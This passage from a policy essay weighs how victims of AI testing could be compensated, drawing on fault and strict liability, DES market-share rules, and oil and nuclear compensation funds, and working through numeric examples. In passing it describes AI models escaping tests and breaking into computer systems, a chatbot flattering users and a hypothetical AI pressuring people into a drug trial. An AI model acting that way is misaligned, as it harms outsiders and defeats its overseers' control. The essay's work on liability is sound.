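A fund or insurer could obtain records by withholding payment until it receives them. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a hacked company's claim until it saw the investigators' report, and the company gave in. This worked because the company both held the report and wanted the money. After an AI test harms someone, the tester has the records but the victim needs the money, so withholding payment would punish the victim instead of the tester.

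The fund should therefore pay the victim first, then base the tester's charge on whether it provides complete records. It could pay the dental practice its $60,000 immediately, then charge the tester $20,000 if it provided complete records within 30 days and the full $60,000 if it didn't. An insurer could also pay the victim first, then use its right to recover money from a tester that breaks the policy's terms.

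A saving of $40,000 might persuade a start-up but not a company that spends $500,000 a day on a review. A regulator could forbid a large developer from running further tests of the same kind until it hands over the records. The payment card industry has long used a similar condition. Businesses that accept cards must agree that a certified investigator will examine any breach of card data and send the findings to the industry, even if their own lawyers object.

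Schwarcz and colleagues propose that a company's internal analysis of a break-in could not be used against it in court, even if the company shared the analysis with insurers and regulators. In return, the company would have to disclose a standard set of facts that victims could use in court. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious system that would automatically preserve raw evidence, separately from the company's own investigation.

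This would suit AI tests. Before a test began, the tester could arrange for a copy of its logs to go to an independent body. The dental practice could then use them to prove what the model did, and engineers could write frankly about why nobody stopped it. The protection should not cover documents written before the incident, such as warnings that managers ignored, because a victim may need those to prove fault.

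Settlements need a separate rule because a tester could pay the practice generously on condition that it never discussed the intrusion. The law could let the two sides keep the amount secret but make any promise to withhold records from regulators unenforceable.

### Keeping dangerous details out of the wrong hands

A full record of an AI hacking test may show criminals how to repeat it. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw, and publishing their steps before the software's maker had fixed it would have put other organisations at risk. Security researchers often give the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Logs may also contain stolen passwords, personal data and the names of victims who don't want publicity.

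These are reasons to control who sees the records and when, not to let the tester keep them all. A regulator could receive the complete logs within days and share them with approved researchers under confidentiality rules. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study its agents, which shows that outsiders can do this work without the company releasing everything. But the company shouldn't choose the investigators each time.

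The public version could leave out the exact commands and still give the type of model, the safeguards in use, the number of test runs, how the model got out and how long the tester took to notice. Under SB 53, California will publish annual anonymised summaries of the reports it receives, starting in 2027. That is slow, given that developers release new models every few months. When a pilot reports an urgent hazard, NASA's staff send an alert to the people who can fix it. An AI regulator could likewise warn other laboratories within days that models had escaped through a particular kind of software tool, without naming the company that discovered it.

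## Harms that no single model covers, and schemes that combine them

All three compensation models assume that somebody can tell a test from ordinary use, trace the harm to a tester, bring a claim and find enough money to pay it. Each assumption fails for some AI harms. Nuclear power and oil shipping raised similar problems decades ago, and governments responded by layering strict liability, insurance and shared funds. A similar system could compensate more victims of AI tests than any single model, but it would do little about untraceable harm and could not pay for the worst catastrophes.

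### Where a test ends and ordinary use begins

Suppose a company runs 500 delivery robots commercially. It loads new steering software onto five of them, compares them with the others for a week and then updates the whole fleet. If one of the five hits a pedestrian during that week, she is the victim of a test. If one of the other 495 hits her that week, or any robot hits her after the update, she has had an ordinary accident, but she can't tell which kind of accident it was.

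Chatbot developers work the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to everyone. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people and endorse bad ideas.

Fault-based liability handles this blurred line best, because a court asks if the company took reasonable care, whether or not it was running a test. A scheme restricted to tests has to define what counts as a test, and companies will adapt to the definition. If only testers must buy insurance, the robot company can skip the comparison and update all 500 robots at once, which is more dangerous. If a fund shields testers from lawsuits, a company can keep its product in testing for years. Google called Gmail a trial version for its first five years, until 2009, by which time it had tens of millions of users.

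For robots, the simplest answer is for operators to carry insurance all year, as car owners do, with higher premiums for untried software. For AI laboratories, a scheme could cover any harm to outsiders from a system the developer is running itself. It would apply to an agent like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal whether the developer was testing the agent or putting it to work. A limited release to chosen customers would still need its own rule.

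### Untraceable and scattered harm

Suppose a dental practice can show that an AI model broke into its computers, but three laboratories were running hacking tests that week and none kept clear logs. Strict liability does not help, because the practice must still show which laboratory's model broke in.

California's Supreme Court addressed this problem in 1980. Women were suing over cancer they blamed on DES, a drug their mothers had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and the women couldn't tell which had made their mothers' pills. The court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the pills.

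If the three laboratories had run 50%, 30% and 20% of the week's tests, they would pay $30,000, $18,000 and $12,000 of the practice's $60,000 loss. Dividing the loss by share suits this case less well than it suited DES, because DES pills were chemically alike, while one laboratory may have isolated its tests far better than the others. A fund could pay the practice without identifying which laboratory caused the loss, and charge less to testers with better barriers and logs.

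The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can reward developers for being hard to trace. A developer that offers a model through its own service can log how people use it. If it lets anyone download the model, victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability strengthens this incentive, because under a fault-based rule the developer must also worry that a court will find the riskier release careless. But that worry matters only when victims can identify the model, so the advantage of a fault-based rule may be small.

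Other harm is traceable but spread thinly across many people. Suppose an employer tests a hiring system on 5,000 women, and a flaw cuts the share invited to interview from 25% to 20%. Because of the flaw, 250 women missed an interview, but perhaps nobody can say which 250. If an interview is worth $2,000 on average, the total loss is $500,000, or $100 for each applicant. Few people would sue for $100, and a liability insurer pays only when somebody claims. A fund could pay everyone on the employer's list of applicants, but first somebody would have to audit the system and find the flaw.

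Courts also disagree about when lost privacy deserves compensation. In January 2025 an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 because its website had passed his internet address to Meta in the United States. The US Supreme Court was stricter in a 2021 case about credit files that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. It ruled that people whose files had never reached anyone outside the company couldn't claim damages in federal court. A fund would have to choose between these views before it could pay anyone.

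### When the tester is in another country

A clinic in Kenya harmed by a test in California would have to sue in California, or win a judgment in Kenya and then ask a California court to enforce it. A national fund might pay only residents, and the tester's insurance might not cover claims from Kenya.

Tran argues in a 2026 paper that cross-border harm will become more common because companies in many countries build on the same few models. One of the paper's examples is an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Tran borrows Louis Pauly's classification, which sorts risks into four types by their complexity and how long the response takes, and argues that AI can produce all four.

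| Type of risk | Example outside AI | How countries have shared the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and short | Vaccine injuries | An international no-fault programme under Covax, the pandemic vaccine-sharing scheme |
| Simple and long | Nuclear accidents | The operator's insurance, then public money |
| Complex and fast | Financial crises | Action through the International Monetary Fund |
| Complex and slow | Environmental damage | Limited cooperation, with disputes over who is responsible |

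The Covax programme is the closest precedent for compensating individual victims, because it paid people even in war zones and places with weak courts. But vaccination protected the public, so Tran finds public money easier to justify there than for AI. The International Monetary Fund is a weaker comparison, since it lends to governments rather than compensating victims.

Nuclear treaties compensate victims abroad. Under the Paris Convention and its supplement, which cover much of western Europe, a nuclear operator must have at least €700 million of cover. Its government adds at least €500 million, and the member states together add €300 million. All claims go to the operator, whoever was at fault. Germany and Austria objected to this rule during drafting, partly because negligent suppliers would escape responsibility.

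The rule would be harder to apply to AI, where several companies may share a test and the one running it may be a start-up. If all claims went to the start-up, victims might get very little. A treaty may also protect only people in countries that have joined it. Until the late 1980s, the Paris Convention and a rival treaty, the Vienna Convention, were separate, so an accident in a country under one didn't automatically create liability to victims in countries under the other. Tran thinks rivalry between the United States and China would make an AI treaty hard to negotiate, and doesn't propose a design for one.

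### How the oil pollution funds pay

The International Oil Pollution Compensation (IOPC) Funds show that a scheme can work without every important country. They had 123 member states at the end of 2025, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026), while the United States was only an observer. They pay for damage in a member state from persistent oil spilled by tankers, wherever the tanker came from.

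The shipowner pays first. Owners are strictly liable and must carry insurance, but they can normally limit what they owe according to the size of the ship (IOPC Funds, 2025). For a small tanker, the limit is roughly $6 million. The main fund then raises the total available to about $280 million, including the owner's share. In the 34 countries that have joined a supplementary fund, up to $1 billion is available.

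The treaty text reproduced in *Overall Limit on Liability of Fund* gives every claimant the same proportion of their loss if claims exceed the fund's limit. If claims totaled $560 million and the limit were $280 million, each claimant would receive half of their loss.

Companies that receive oil by sea in member states pay for the funds. A general levy covers administration and roughly the first $5.6 million of the fund's costs for each spill, and a separate levy covers larger spills, according to IOPC Funds (2025). The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* reports that in 2025 the main fund called for £5 million for the *Princess Empress*, which sank off the Philippines in 2023. That spill had already led to 34,063 paid claims, so a fund can handle harm spread over many people when the cause is obvious.

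The main fund also pays when nobody can find the polluter. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled oil that reached Bonaire. In late 2025, IOPC Funds (2025) still listed the barge's flag as unknown and had found no insurer. By March 2026 the fund had paid about TT$61 million (roughly US$9 million) after reviewing claims worth TT$189 million, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. Claimants can seek more until February 2027.

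An AI fund could likewise compensate a victim who can prove that a test caused the harm but can't identify the tester. It could also charge companies for the AI services they sell in member states, as the oil funds charge for oil received there, so it wouldn't need the tester's home country to join. But if too many testers went uninsured, the other contributors would have to pay for the harm those testers caused. The oil funds face the same risk from the "dark fleet" of uninsured and unsafe tankers.

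### Losses larger than anyone can pay

American nuclear law has one of the largest shared pools. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. They can owe 5% more if claims still exceed the money available. These layers total just over $16 billion, which is the most the industry can owe. Congress decides whether to provide more if claims exceed that limit.

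The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the second layer industry self-insurance. After an accident, every owner pays the same amount per reactor, whether or not they caused it. Like members of a mutual insurer, owners therefore have reason to care about one another's safety.

The scheme paid quickly after its biggest test so far, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Losses can be much larger. The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion) in compensation for the disaster there.

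A similar pool for AI would be much smaller, since five developers paying $158 million each would provide $790 million. Each would have to promise $3 billion to match the nuclear pool.

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI because its limit on liability passes the cost of the worst accidents to the public. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of catastrophe themselves or through insurers. However, removing the limit would not increase a developer's ability to pay claims.

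### Charging for catastrophes before they happen

Weil proposes charging for the risk of catastrophe in smaller cases through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's actual loss. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks or pressures 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It would therefore add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

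The $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if a smaller case was certain to be discovered first. If the chance of that was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay only $200 million, and the award would need to be $20 billion to cover the whole risk.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for dividing the award among victims:

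S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss from harms small enough to compensate. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of harm would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

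Suppose a model escapes and causes $600,000 of harm, including the dental practice's $60,000, and the court puts N at $1 million. The practice's loss is a tenth of the total, so its starting share of N is $100,000. If precautions against this kind of break-in reduce the catastrophic risk only half as much as the average, the practice gets $50,000.

This adjustment is meant to make developers do more than prevent small, visible incidents. A commenter on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* worried that developers would prevent only those, and Weil agreed that this was a potential problem. He also accepts that his proposal fails if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe.

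American law is another obstacle. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. The award in the drug trial example is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, but a legislature could not override a constitutional limit.

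Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates would be erratic, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in precautions. Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That knowledge helps a jury choose which dangers to examine, but under Weil's formula the jury must still judge the risk as it looked before the failure. The awards would also give testers another strong reason to hide incidents.

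Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the chance of disaster. The government would cover the losses and could spend the fees on safety research. Developers would therefore pay for the risk even if no warning ever came. But they would also help estimate the risks that determine their own fees, so the scheme would have to rely on independent experts, payments for honest answers and fines for collusion.

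### Dividing a $30 million loss

For losses short of a catastrophe, a layered scheme could borrow from oil and nuclear law. The tester's insurer would pay first, without proof of fault. A shared pool would pay when the loss exceeded the policy limit or nobody could find an insurer or tester. The insurer and the pool could then recover money from a careless tester.

Suppose an escaped model shuts down a hospital's systems and causes a $30 million loss. The tester has a $10 million policy and belongs to a pool of 20 testers, who share the pool's costs equally after each incident. The insurer pays the hospital $10 million and the pool pays the remaining $20 million.

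Investigators then ask whether the tester was careless. An insurer can't normally sue its own customer for carelessness, because the policy is partly meant to cover it. The law would have to allow such a suit here, at least when the tester had dropped a promised precaution. The table shows who ultimately bears the loss, excluding premiums. In the last column, the insurer and the pool divide the tester's $12 million in proportion to what they paid.

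| | Careful tester | Careless tester with ample money | Careless tester with $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | $1 million | $30 million | $12 million |
| Insurer | $10 million | $0 | $6 million |
| Other pool members | $19 million | $0 | $12 million |
| **Hospital receives** | **$30 million** | **$30 million** | **$30 million** |

The hospital is paid in full each time and doesn't have to wait for the argument about fault to be settled. A rich tester has a strong reason to be careful, but a weaker one if it expects to escape blame. If investigators can prove carelessness only half the time, the tester will treat the $30 million bill as about $15 million.

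The poor tester can't lose more than $12 million, so somebody else has to watch it. If the pool had first claim on the tester's money, it would recover all $12 million and the insurer would recover nothing. The insurer would then lose $10 million and the other members $8 million, which would give the insurer more reason to inspect a poor tester before selling it a policy.

The scheme charges careful testers too little. If a careful test has a 1% chance of causing this loss, the expected harm is $300,000. The tester pays a $100,000 premium and expects to pay $10,000 through the pool, so it would run the test even if the results were worth only $200,000. A risk-rated pool levy of $200,000, paid in advance, would correct this if anyone could estimate the risk.

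If nobody could identify the tester, the pool would pay the whole $30 million, or $1.5 million per member, and seek to recover it if the tester was found later. For a $1 billion loss, the insurer would pay $10 million and the pool $200 million, so victims would get 21 cents on the dollar unless the government added more.

### What each camp would still reject

Defenders of fault-based liability would object that a careful tester pays for accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented, including its competitors'. Ramakrishnan also questions why a government compensation scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. He would rather change negligence law so that a jury could infer carelessness when a model's behavior resembles a crime or the model plainly fails to perform safely. The hospital would have a better chance of winning, but it would still have to sue, and a tester that persuaded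 the jury it had been careful would owe nothing.

Supporters of no-fault funds could accept the order of payment but might dislike the recourse, because it reopens the question of fault. They would also have to decide whether taxpayers should add money when the pool runs out.

Many supporters of strict liability would object mainly to any limit on what the tester owes. Weil's objection to Price-Anderson would apply if the law protected testers once the pool had paid. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would let victims of AI catastrophes bring class actions and void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. It would probably reject a pool that took away the right to sue.

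Supporters of insurance disagree about what it should cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues against a broad requirement with low limits, such as the $10 million policy in the example. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants a narrow requirement that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer. Trout reasons that insurers can improve safety most where ordinary market pressure is weakest. But a requirement limited to catastrophes would not help the hospital.
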